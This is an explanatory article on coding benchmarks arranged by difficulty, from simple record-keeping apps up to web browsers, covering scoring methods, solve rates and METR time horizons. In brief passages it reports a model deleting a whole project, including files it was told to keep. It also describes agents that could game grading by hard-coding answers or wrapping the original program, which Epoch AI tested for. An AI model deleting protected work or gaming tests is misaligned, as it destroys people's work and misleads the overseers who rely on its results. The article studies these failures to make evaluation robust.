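# Difficulty-ladder benchmarks for AI coding systems, from simple applications to browsers

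## What a difficulty ladder is and what it is meant to find

A difficulty ladder is a set of software-building tasks that runs from easy to hard, all scored the same way. An AI system attempts every task, and the results show how hard the tasks can get before its programs stop working or become too tangled to maintain. Each level, or rung, has several tasks of similar difficulty, so that one lucky or unlucky attempt doesn't decide the result. One proposed ladder starts with a CRUD application, a simple program for keeping records, and ends with a web browser.

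Some evidence already exists for both ends of that range. At the easy end, the best models succeed most of the time. Kryukov and Petrov (2026), who keep a leaderboard of tasks in the web toolkit Ruby on Rails, reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. On *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), a leaderboard for complete small web applications from the AI testing company Vals AI, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on December 3 with 83.5%. Such work is roughly "routine", though no model on that leaderboard consistently delivers applications that pass every test.

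At the top of the difficulty range, there are only demonstrations. In January 2026, a swarm of agents at the coding company Cursor wrote a browser that the company's chief executive said "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). Such a project has no easier projects to compare it with on the same scale, so it doesn't show where quality starts to decline between a note-taking application and a browser.

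### The parts of the test

A difficulty ladder tests a coding agent, which is a language model that writes code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again over many steps, using tools such as a command line and a file editor. The software around the model, called the harness, provides these tools, manages the model's memory and runs the loop that feeds each result back. Harnesses affect scores more than a newcomer might expect. *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench* (Krishnan, 2025) describes models that scored zero because they were still adding features when their five hours ran out and had not prepared the application to start up. Vals AI then made a small change to the harness so that it warned the models 30 minutes before the end.

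Every task begins with a specification, which describes what the finished program must do. One Vals AI specification describes "Zeeter", a site where people post short messages, follow one another, comment and search. Krishnan considers a specification fair if independent developers could work from it and pass 100% of the tests. The agent never sees those tests while it works, so they are called hidden tests. If it could read them all, it might write a program that only stores the expected answers. For Zeeter, the tests are instructions to a second AI agent, which opens the finished site in a browser and clicks through it as a user would.

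A run that passes every test is a full solve, and the solve rate is the share of tasks or runs that end in a full solve. Not every benchmark reports it. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which agents rebuild existing programs, counts a program as solved only if it passes every test. Vals AI's 83.5% is instead the average share of tests that an application passes. The two measures can differ widely. When the leader's average stood at 61.8% in March 2026, *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8.8% of the applications from the top five models passed every test.

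The last term is saturation, which happens when models solve nearly all of a benchmark's tasks, so it no longer separates the best of them. A saturated benchmark can hide large differences between models. Tran and colleagues report that MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were 2.8 percentage points apart on SWE-bench, a test of repairs to existing code, but 42.7 points apart when they had to build whole applications. A ladder delays saturation by including rungs that no current model can reach, so the upper rungs still separate models once the lower ones are saturated.

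### From keeping records to displaying the web

CRUD stands for create, read, update and delete, the four things a program can do to a stored record. In the difficulty scale of *WebCoderBench* (2026), a basic CRUD application manages one kind of object, such as notes or to-do items, without complex relations between records. The user fills in a form, and the program checks the input, writes it to a database and shows the updated list. Ready-made libraries supply most of the code, and a person can try out every function in a few minutes. *WebCoderBench* and *Cookie-Bench* (2026), which has four levels, both put this work on their second level, but the first calls it "simple" and the other "medium", so level names evidently reveal little about how difficulty compares between benchmarks.

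CRUD also gets harder inside a real product. The team behind Laravel, another web toolkit, argues that the hard part of long coding jobs is usually the business logic and rarely another CRUD interface. *SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026) had eight models copy well-known commercial products such as Calendly and Shopify, three times each. The copies' CRUD tests passed only 53% of the time. The models date from mid-2026 and several were weak, so today's leaders would probably do better. Each product's basic features, including login, passed between 68% and 91% of tests, but its central capability passed between 0% and 66%. In 22 of the 24 Shopify copies, two shoppers could both buy the last item in stock.

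A browser engine has far more work to do. It turns HTML, CSS and JavaScript into a working page. HTML gives the page its content and structure, CSS sets its appearance, and JavaScript makes it behave like a program. The engine first reads the HTML into a tree of elements, and it must handle the malformed HTML that is common on real websites. It then decides which style rules apply to each element, calculates the size and position of every box, and draws the result. Whenever a script changes something, the engine may have to repeat much of this work.

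The standards for these languages are long, and their parts interact. If a line of text wraps differently, everything below it moves, and a script may be measuring those positions and reacting to them. An agent can therefore implement each feature correctly on its own and still get the page wrong. A browser that takes ten seconds to respond to a scroll has also failed, even if every pixel ends up in the right place. The engine must also run code from strangers without letting it read the user's files or the bank account open in the next tab. A note-taking application for one person faces almost none of this. The programmer Simon Willison counts a new browser among the most complicated software projects imaginable, but he also notes in *4 posts tagged "browser-challenge"* (Willison, 2026) that public test suites for the web standards already exist, which makes the job easier.

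### What a ladder should return

According to Krishnan, a good benchmark is meant to find the hardest task a model can do and the easiest task it can't. Krishnan credited this framing to Alex Gu, an MIT researcher who worked on Vibe Code Bench.

An average score answers neither of Gu's two questions, but a curve of success against difficulty comes closer. For one model, let *p*(*d*) be the number of full solves on rung *d* divided by the number of attempts there. Plotting *p*(*d*) against *d* gives that model's curve. If a model solved every program up to some rung and none above it, the answers to Gu's questions would be adjacent rungs. Real models sometimes finish a hard program and fail an easier one, so there is usually a stretch of the ladder where the outcome is uncertain. The width of that stretch matters too, because a model that drops off suddenly is easier to plan around than one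 that becomes less reliable over many rungs, even if the two have the same average.

The March results from Tran and colleagues give a rough idea of such a curve, using the average share of tests passed instead of the solve rate. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 81.9% on easy applications, 57.9% on medium ones and 13.1% on hard ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.2%, 54.1% and 20.9%. Claude had the lower overall score but did better on the hard applications, though that lead might be noise because there were only eight of them. A more serious problem with treating these groups as a ladder is that the team sorted the applications by how often the 16 models passed them, which all but guarantees that the average falls from one group to the next. To locate a limit, a ladder needs an order fixed before the models run.

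The curve is most directly useful for deciding what to delegate. A company that wants a booking system needs to know whether booking systems come before the curve drops. This matters more for people who can't inspect the code they receive, which is nearly everyone, since by Krishnan's figure less than 0.5% of the population can program. The curve also helps buyers compare models by price. On the December leaderboard, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 79.5% at about $3 per application, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 83.5% at about $22. Whether the extra four points are worth seven times the money depends on which rungs they come from, and an average can't show that.

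A ladder also makes progress easier to describe. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quoted an estimate from MirrorCode's developers that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. The example is more informative than the percentage. But measuring progress also requires a common score. Rašić, in *Vibecode Benchmarks*, has collected versions of the same four small games from many models since 2025. Visitors can play the games and judge them, but there is no shared scale on which to plot the results.

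Forecasters would plot the highest rung that models had reached at each date and extend the line. Time horizons, which express difficulty as human working time, are already used this way. The rungs need known spacing, because otherwise a jump of two rungs in a year means little. Suites of this kind are expensive, and the speakers in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* talk of millions of dollars. One of them suspected that the money would still be well spent, because knowing what AI can and can't do matters more as it grows more powerful.

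### From single functions to whole programs

The tasks in coding benchmarks have grown larger as models have improved. HumanEval, which OpenAI published in 2021, asked a model to write a single function from a description and ran tests on the code. *Web-Bench* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best score had reached 99.4% by May 2025. SWE-bench, which a Princeton group released in 2023, asked models to fix reported problems in real software projects. The original set had 2,294 problems, but most AI companies report results on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 that human reviewers checked. Raykar (2025) put the median solution at only four lines of code and noted that over 40% of the problems come from one project, the web framework Django. In June 2026 Digital Applied (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, which leaves little room for higher scores.

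People were testing AI tools on whole programs well before proper benchmarks for this existed. In June 2023 the developers of gpt-engineer, an early tool that asked a model for an entire codebase, ran it on 11 small applications. The password generator worked, the weather application did not, and a URL shortener started up and then hit a database error. An early graded ladder, *AppBench*, came from a Stanford course project by McLaughlin, Mo and colleagues in the winter of 2025. It gave seven agents nine prompts on five levels, from a static welcome page to a trading page with live stock prices. Quality scores stayed above 75% through the third level, slipped on the fourth and fell sharply on the fifth. Nine prompts are very few, but a ladder is meant to find this kind of decline. Vibe Code Bench followed in November 2025, and its top score rose from 61.8% in March 2026 to 83.5% in December,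 under a stricter rule for passing a test. Benchmarks with larger programs appeared during 2026. *ProgramBench* (2026) has agents rebuild 200 existing programs, from small command-line tools to the video converter FFmpeg and the interpreter for the PHP language. The 20 tasks of *SWE-Marathon* (2026) include reproducing whole libraries and copying complete web products. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a vague request and lets it ask questions.

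None of these runs from a CRUD application to a browser. A search in early December 2026 found no published suite that does, and no earlier statement of the proposal in those terms, though one may exist somewhere less visible. *ProgramBench* has the widest range of the suites found, but its tasks are standalone executables. It has no obvious counterpart to the database-backed web application at the bottom of the proposed ladder, and the large programs it names do not include a browser. Combining existing suites wouldn't close the gap either, because an agent in *ProgramBench* has a finished program to run and copy, while an agent in Vibe Code Bench has less than a page of text, and a score of 60% on one has no fixed relation to 60% on the other.

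There are four main approaches to finding the point where quality falls. The first is to grade whole programs of increasing size against hidden tests. The second is to rank tasks by the time a skilled person would need and look for the length at which agents begin to fail. The third is to skip the easier tasks, set agents to work on a browser or a compiler, and study what breaks. People rarely write software once and leave it alone, so the fourth is to have an agent extend a single project, one set of requirements after another, until its own earlier code makes further work difficult.

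## The case for grading whole programs

Most coding tests give the model a problem that someone has already narrowed. In SWE-bench, for example, the model usually changes a few lines of existing software that its developers have already divided into files. An agent that writes a program from scratch has to decide how to divide it into parts, what information each part keeps and which part to write first. A poor decision may cause no trouble for hours and then make every later step harder. People who favour grading whole programs argue that only a finished program reveals such decisions, and that a series of increasingly large programs will show how large a program an agent can keep coherent.

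Krishnan describes a check at Vals AI that illustrates the argument. Most applications in Vibe Code Bench need a database and user accounts, and the test environment also offers services for payments and email. The researchers wrote a small trial application that made minimal use of each service, and they revised their instructions until every leading model could build it. Those models therefore had the separate skills, but several months later the best model averaged only 61.8% on the full applications. Some of the loss must come from full-size features being harder than minimal ones, but Krishnan also saw models go wrong in ways that are unlikely on a small task.

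Some models chose a directory structure or a set of libraries early on that caused errors much later. The better models noticed and fixed these errors, while weaker ones let them pile up until they abandoned the work, or kept starting again from scratch. Gemini 2.5 sometimes deleted the whole project, including settings files it had been told to keep. GPT-5 sometimes used up its five hours on a command that never finished. These models are from 2025, and their successors presumably make such mistakes less often. The failures still illustrate the case for grading whole programs, because a model that writes only one function never has to deal with the later effects of its choice of libraries.

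### How to grade a program of unknown shape

Whole programs are hard to grade because two correct ones may have nothing in common internally. The Vals AI team first wanted to use unit tests, which are short pieces of code that call one part of a program and check the answer. But a unit test must refer to that part by name, and if the team had dictated the names, its specifications would no longer have resembled what an ordinary customer might write. The team chose the browser-using agent instead.

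The benchmark has 100 specifications, based on popular consumer applications, start-up ideas and case studies from consulting firms. Together they have about 1,000 workflows, such as signing up and posting a message, and about 10,000 steps. In the original version, an application passed a workflow if more than 90% of the steps worked. The team took that threshold from the rate at which human testers agreed with one another. Grading one application cost $10 to $20, often more than building it.

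The leading model now averages 83.5% on small web applications, which are no longer very difficult for the best models. Benchmarks need larger programs to find the point where quality drops.

However, an agent is less likely to fully solve a bigger program, even if it plans perfectly well. Suppose a program has *n* requirements and an agent meets each one with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all of them is *q*ⁿ. If *q* stays at 0.99, that chance falls from 90% for 10 requirements to 37% for 100 and less than one in 10,000 for 1,000, only because the agent has more chances to make a mistake.

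The average share of requirements met, by contrast, stays at 99% in this example however large the program is. If that share falls in practice as programs grow, either the individual requirements have become harder or one mistake is breaking many of them at once. People who worry about structure have the second possibility in mind. The formula is only a rough guide because real mistakes aren't independent, but it gives a reason to look at both kinds of score.

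### Programs built from a written standard

For programs larger than a booking site, a benchmark's makers need a specification that settles thousands of small questions, as technical standards already do. In *SWE-AGI*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents build 22 systems from such documents. The systems include readers for common file formats, front ends for programming languages, a decoder for zip archives and a SAT solver (a program that looks for a way to make a set of logical conditions all true). The core of each system takes 1,000 to 10,000 lines of code, which the team equates to weeks or months of work for an experienced developer.

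The agent receives the standard, a task description, a list of the functions the program must expose, and a tenth of the tests. It writes, tests and submits the program. An evaluator then runs the hidden tests and reports whether the program passed, and the agent can keep revising and resubmitting. A task counts as solved only if the final version compiles and passes every hidden test.

All the code must be in MoonBit, a young programming language with few libraries, which limits how much memorised code can help an agent. The agent may search the web, but it will seldom find a finished MoonBit version of what it has to build. The language's compiler also reports many kinds of mistake to the agent before the program runs.

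Zhang and colleagues rated six tasks easy, eight medium and eight hard, based mainly on the estimated amount of code but also on features such as strict rules for recovering from errors. Unlike the groups in Vibe Code Bench, these tiers don't depend on how the models scored.

Scores still fell as the tasks got harder. The four models that attempted every task all solved the six easy ones, so subtracting six from each total gives that model's score on the other 16.

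| Model | Easy tasks solved (of 6) | Medium and hard tasks solved (of 16) | Total (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Zhang and colleagues also report that the two Codex models dropped sharply on the hard tasks, while the two Claude models began to falter on the medium ones. If the Codex models solved all eight medium tasks, as that contrast suggests, then GPT-5.3-Codex solved five of the eight hard tasks and GPT-5.2-Codex solved three. With only eight tasks in a tier, each task changes the solve rate by 12.5 percentage points, so the exact rates mean little. Where the decline starts is more informative, and it can't be seen from totals of 19 and 15 alone.

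Six weaker models attempted only the easy tier, and most solved no more than two tasks. Kimi K2.5 passed 92% of the tests in that tier but solved only two of its six tasks. Near misses like these are expected when a program must meet many requirements, and they don't suggest that the program was badly broken.

The agents' logs are better evidence about structure. As the programs grew, reading code replaced writing it as the main bottleneck. An agent can view a 300-line program all at once, but in a 10,000-line program it has to find its way around its own earlier work, and a muddled layout slows it down at every step. GPT-5.2-Codex used a larger share of its actions to understand code, while GPT-5.3-Codex used a larger share for debugging, took far fewer actions in all and solved more tasks. So a large share of reading isn't in itself a sign of a better agent.

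The tasks test planning only partially, though, because Zhang and colleagues fixed each program's interface (its function names, inputs and outputs) and left the agent to design only the internals. Standards are also much more precise than most customers' requests. The tasks are still useful for a ladder that ends in a browser, because agents had to build some of a browser's components, including parsers for HTML, JavaScript and web addresses. The set has no task for page layout or drawing, where the parts of a browser depend on one another most.

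### Starting from nothing

A coding task can be made harder by requiring more lines of code or by taking away the starting code. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the second method to set its two difficulty levels. In the easy tasks the agent completes a partly written project, and in the hard ones it gets only the description. Lu, Zhang and colleagues began with about 2,800 problems from a website that grades university students' programming coursework, and kept 20 that call for a complete project. The projects include interpreters (programs that run other programs), storage components and management systems. The human solutions have about ten source files each.

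The main result is an execution score, the weighted share of tests that the program passes within set time and memory limits. A final score adds a code review, worth 20%, which checks for rule violations such as the use of forbidden libraries. Lu and colleagues ran several models in several harnesses, and the table gives the execution scores for six of the model-harness combinations.

| Harness | Model | Easy | Hard |
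|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5 | 79 | 69 |
| Cursor | GPT-5 | 70 | 68 |
| Codex | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66 | 32 |
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71 | 60 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Pro | 75 | 36 |
| Cursor | Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 71 |

These scores are averages of tests passed, so accumulated small errors can't explain a fall from 66 to 32. The agents got worse at meeting individual requirements. It is hard to tell why, because the hard tasks start from scratch and are also different programs from the easy ones. An agent might have built the easy projects just as well from scratch, or it might have failed the hard ones even with half the code provided.

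The harness matters as much as the model. On the easy tasks, Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same in Google's Gemini CLI as in Cursor, but on the hard tasks it scored twice as high in Cursor. Sonnet 4.5 shows the same pattern in Codex and Cursor. Between the easy and hard levels, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell sharply in Gemini CLI but stayed almost level in Cursor. The difficulty at which a model fails therefore depends on both the model and its harness.

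There is reason to be cautious about these numbers. Judging from the overall averages, only five of the 20 tasks are hard, and each combination attempted each task once. One program that fails completely takes 20 points off the hard score, so the gap between 36 and 71 could come from two bad runs. The models are also at least a year old.

Wrong answers made up 42% of the agents' failures, and programs that ran too slowly made up 14%. Agents averaged 138 turns per problem, and longer sessions tended to score lower. Hard problems take longer, but the extra turns evidently didn't make up for the difficulty. This fits Krishnan's account, in which later work fails to repair early mistakes.

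*FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies the starting point more cleanly, by keeping the feature the same and changing only the surrounding code. At the first level the agent adds the feature to an existing project, and at the second it builds the same functionality from scratch.

To make such a task, the team takes a Python project that comes with tests and records which functions run during each test. It uses those records to find the code that only one feature needs, then removes that code. The tests for that feature must now fail, and a sample of the other tests must still pass, to check that the removal broke nothing else. Restoring the code must make every test pass again, so each task has at least one known solution.

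The agent gets a description of the missing feature, with its exact name, inputs and outputs. Without these details, a good solution might fail because it used a different name. The team collected 200 tasks across 24 projects, and each task needs more than 100 lines of new code.

An agent could do better at either level. An existing project supplies helper functions that the agent would otherwise have to write, but the agent must first find and understand them, and it can break code that used to work. If an agent does well with an existing project and badly without one, it struggles to write the surrounding code. The opposite result would suggest that it struggles to read other people's code. ProjDevBench can't separate these explanations, because its easy and hard tasks are different projects.

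Models from late 2025 found the two levels together very difficult. Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, solved 11.0% of the tasks, although it had solved 74.4% on SWE-bench. GPT-5.1-Codex solved 12.5%. On an average task, each passed a little over 40% of the tests for the new feature, so many attempts were far from finished. The drop from SWE-bench is steep for tasks that are still much smaller than a whole program, and it supports the view that success with small repairs is a poor guide to larger work. But the overall rates mix the two levels, and only the difference between the levels would show how much harder it is to start from nothing.

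### Rebuilding a program without seeing its code

A written specification always leaves something out. MirrorCode avoids much of this problem by giving the agent a finished reference program to imitate. When the documentation doesn't say how the program handles an empty file, the agent can run the program on one and see what happens. Epoch AI developed the benchmark with METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out complex tasks on their own, and the two published preliminary results in April 2026.

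The benchmark has 25 reference programs in three size groups. Ten are small, and the other 15 are medium or large. All of them run from the command line, where the user types a command and gets text back. They include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for data, biology, encryption and compression. Epoch AI describes the steps of an attempt as follows.

1. The agent receives the documentation, some example inputs and a copy of the reference program that it can run but not read. It has no internet access, so it can't look up the original code or download libraries.
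2. It runs the reference program with any commands it likes and studies the output. From this it has to design a program of its own. It has no original code to translate piece by piece.
3. It writes the program in a language that the task prescribes. At any time it can run the visible tests and see how it is doing. When the session grows too long for the model to keep in memory, the harness condenses the earlier part so that work can go on.
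4. After the agent submits its code, the evaluators copy it to a separate machine where the reference program is absent. There they run all the tests, including hidden ones, which make up 34% of the total on average.
5. A test passes only if the new program prints exactly what the original printed, error messages included.

Hidden tests catch stored answers. An agent might also write a thin wrapper that passes every command to the original program, but this fails because the separate machine doesn't have the original. Epoch AI told agents to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded with the current set-up. Models may still remember some of the original code from training, since the programs are open source.

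Exact matching makes grading easy and objective, but it limits which programs a benchmark can include. Two web pages can both be correct without matching in every character, and a browser's output is a picture that changes as the user scrolls and clicks. Exact matching therefore suits compilers and data tools much better than CRUD applications or browsers, the two ends of the difficulty ladder.

Epoch AI allows unusually large budgets. Many benchmarks stop an agent after about $1 to $10 of computing, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A single run of one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600, and the agent worked for 19 days without human help. Budgets matter when grading whole programs because larger programs take more computing. If a $10 limit stops an agent partway through a task that needs $250, scores will fall as programs get larger, whether or not the agent could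 have finished with more money.

### What agents had rebuilt by June 2026

The full results came out in June. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* lists Claude Opus 4.7 first with a solve rate of 56%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 32%. The solve rate is the share of runs that passed every test, averaged over the programs, as The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) explains. A program that the agent rebuilds in half of its runs counts as half. The developers of all three models have since released stronger ones.

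The results look better if one success per program is enough. Clark quotes the MirrorCode paper as finding that 17 of the 25 programs (68%) had at least one perfect run. Four more had a run that passed over 99% of the tests, and the remaining four did not. The 68% is higher than the leading model's 56% partly because it combines the successes of all the models, and partly because an agent may rebuild a program in one run and fail in the next.

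The best-known case is gotree, a tool that biologists use to work with evolutionary trees. It has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. The one failure involved a rarely used command for editing dates, but the benchmark requires every test to pass, so gotree doesn't count as solved.

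Results by size fit the idea of a difficulty ladder well. All the models reliably rebuilt small programs such as uuid, according to The Decoder, and none solved a large one. Opus 4.7 averaged 56% overall. Even if it had solved all ten small programs in every run, they would have contributed only 40 points, so its average solve rate on the 15 larger programs must be at least 27%. The same calculation gives GPT-5.5 at least 7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro could have earned its whole 32% on small programs, and it can't have solved all ten of them every time.

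Only ten programs are small, so at least seven of the 17 with a perfect run were medium or large, and all of these were medium if no large program had a perfect run. Judged by perfect runs, then, the best models of June 2026 reached their limit somewhere between the medium and large groups. Size is only a rough guide to difficulty, though, because some programs were much harder than their length would suggest.

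The Decoder's report that no model solved a large program seems to conflict with a passage from the paper, quoted by Clark, which says that AI models "successfully reimplemented" large programs such as pkl. Pkl is a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code, almost four times as many as gotree. The likeliest explanation is that the two sources use different standards. The paper also describes gotree as successfully reimplemented, although even the best versions failed a test, so the phrase must include near-perfect copies. The Decoder was describing a chart that counted only perfect ones. If so, both reports are right, and pkl is probably one of the four programs that passed over 99% of the tests but not all of them.

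The difference affects what the results show about planning. Even when a model failed to rebuild a program completely, it typically passed at least 90% of the tests. A program with a badly broken structure would be unlikely to pass that many. Much of the decline in MirrorCode may therefore occur because a perfect score is less likely when there are more tests. With 2,001 independent tests and a 99.9% chance of passing each, an agent would get a perfect score only 14% of the time.

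ProjDevBench reports less encouraging results, with the average share of tests passed falling by half for some agents. Its models were older and had less help. A MirrorCode agent can query the reference program as often as it likes, run the visible tests at any time and spend hundreds of dollars. With that much feedback, it can find a structural mistake while there is still time to fix it. The number of lines at which an agent's structure fails therefore depends on how much help the task provides. Grading whole programs can still locate that limit, but only for one kind of specification and one budget at a time.

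Newer models can raise or lower the cost of this kind of testing. GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree in several programming languages, for $100 to $400 each time.

### Why the leaderboard has different scores

Since the paper was published, Epoch AI has kept a leaderboard for new models, and it still describes the benchmark as not fully solved. The leaderboard leaves out the ten small programs. Agents rebuild each of the remaining 15 in two languages, usually Go, which is widely used, and Ada, for which much less code exists to learn from. Each model attempts the resulting 30 tasks three times. An attempt may use up to 10 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and last up to seven days.

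The paper's scores came from different conditions, in which agents attempted all 25 programs and had to write the small and medium ones in six languages. The token budget was one billion for the small and medium programs, the large ones had a separate budget, and there was no time limit.

Comparing a leaderboard score with one from the paper can easily mislead, and no formula converts one into the other. If a new model scores 40% on the leaderboard, that looks worse than the 56% Opus 4.7 scored in the paper, but without the small programs the 56% might fall to as little as 27%. Of the other changes, having ten times as many tokens should help with the medium programs, but the time limit would have stopped the 19-day run after a week. Ada probably lowers the average, by an amount that may depend on the model.

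The leaderboard's design makes sense for comparing the strongest models, which would all get nearly full marks on the small programs, but a difficulty ladder has to keep those programs. Without them, a score of 20% could come from a model that handles everything up to a certain size or from one that is unreliable even with a program as simple as uuid.

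## The case for ranking tasks by human working time

Lines of code are only a rough guide to difficulty. METR instead compares tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In one of its tasks, the agent must speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing code for graphics cards. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this takes programmers about eight hours. It therefore ranks above any task that takes them four hours, regardless of what the other program does or how long its code is.

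METR can use this scale to compare models that no single ordinary test could usefully score, because a test easy enough for GPT-2 would be trivial for GPT-5. Lee notes that GPT-2 could complete tasks that take a person about two seconds, while GPT-5 could complete tasks that take around three hours, or 5,400 times as long. If a difficulty ladder also used human working time, readers would know how far apart its rungs are, which labels like "easy" and "hard" don't show.

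METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) also argues that long tasks should be hard for AI because agents often have the skills for each step of a job but struggle to string many steps together. A task that takes a person longer usually has more steps. METR found that human time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

The argument only works for tasks whose parts depend on one another. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. On a difficulty ladder, an application with 200 unrelated forms might take a person weeks to build, but it would be one short task repeated 200 times. Building page layout for a browser is much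 closer to METR's typical long task.

### Timing the people

METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks. These professionals work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and average about five years of relevant experience. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is the square root of 2 × 8, or four hours, while the ordinary average is five. Four hours is twice the shorter time and half the longer one, so the geometric mean suits a scale on which doublings matter.

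When nobody has completed a task, or METR never asked anyone to try, a researcher estimates the time, sometimes with an expert's help. In a March 2026 note, METR calculated that about 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. So if a researcher estimates eight hours, the true length could plausibly be anywhere from two to 32 hours.

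The people METR hires know their field but start each task without prior context. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as something a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already worked on the project would often need less time, so METR's figures probably overestimate how long an expert takes in everyday work, and so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a working day.

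This gap should be smaller on a ladder of new programs, since nobody is familiar with code that doesn't exist yet, but it wouldn't disappear. An engineer who had already built a browser would presumably build a second much faster than a capable newcomer would build a first. The makers of a ladder have to decide which of these people they mean by "a skilled person", and the choice probably matters most on the top rungs.

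### From passes and failures to a time horizon

Each agent attempts every task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success on a task of any length:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* = β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *t* is the task's human time and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The difference between the two logarithms is the number of doublings between the task and the horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, *x* is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%.

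METR fits *h* and β separately for each agent, choosing the values that make the agent's actual passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that the family doesn't dominate the result.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.7. A four-hour task is two doublings below the horizon, so *x* is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and the formula gives about an 80% chance of success.

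| Human time | Doublings below the horizon | *x* | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 | 4.2 | 98.5% |
| 1 hour | 4 | 2.8 | 94% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 8 hours | 1 | 0.7 | 67% |
| 16 hours | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 32 hours | −1 | −0.7 | 33% |
| 64 hours | −2 | −1.4 | 20% |

This agent's 80% horizon is therefore about four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. (METR's March note uses natural logarithms, in which the same slope is about 1.01.) Higher reliability requires much shorter tasks, and the same curve puts the 99% horizon at only about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

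A 50% horizon mostly reflects a mixture of tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't, though people often read it as an even chance of success on every task of that length. METR's example is GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

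This matters to anyone who plans to rerun an agent when it fails. If each attempt at a task had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. For GPT-5, repeated attempts could not have raised the figure much above two-thirds, because it failed the remaining tasks every time. Human time evidently doesn't capture everything that makes a task hard for a model. A ladder therefore needs several different programs on each rung, and extra runs of one program can't replace them.

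The horizon also isn't the time that an agent spends working. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people.

### Running out of long tasks

METR can locate an agent's horizon only if its suite includes tasks that the agent fails. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human timings for only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest.

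METR then recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives five of them in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

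GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% although the model had not changed. Estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time of the leading horizon fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Replacing a program in a ladder would cause the same problem, so its makers would have to rerun some older models to keep the scale steady.

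METR also switched evaluation software, which made little difference. On the new suite, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. Lu and colleagues found a much larger effect when they changed the harness on their hard projects.

The larger suite was adequate for only a few weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is so high because the model failed too few long tasks to constrain it. No task in the suite was longer than about 30 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

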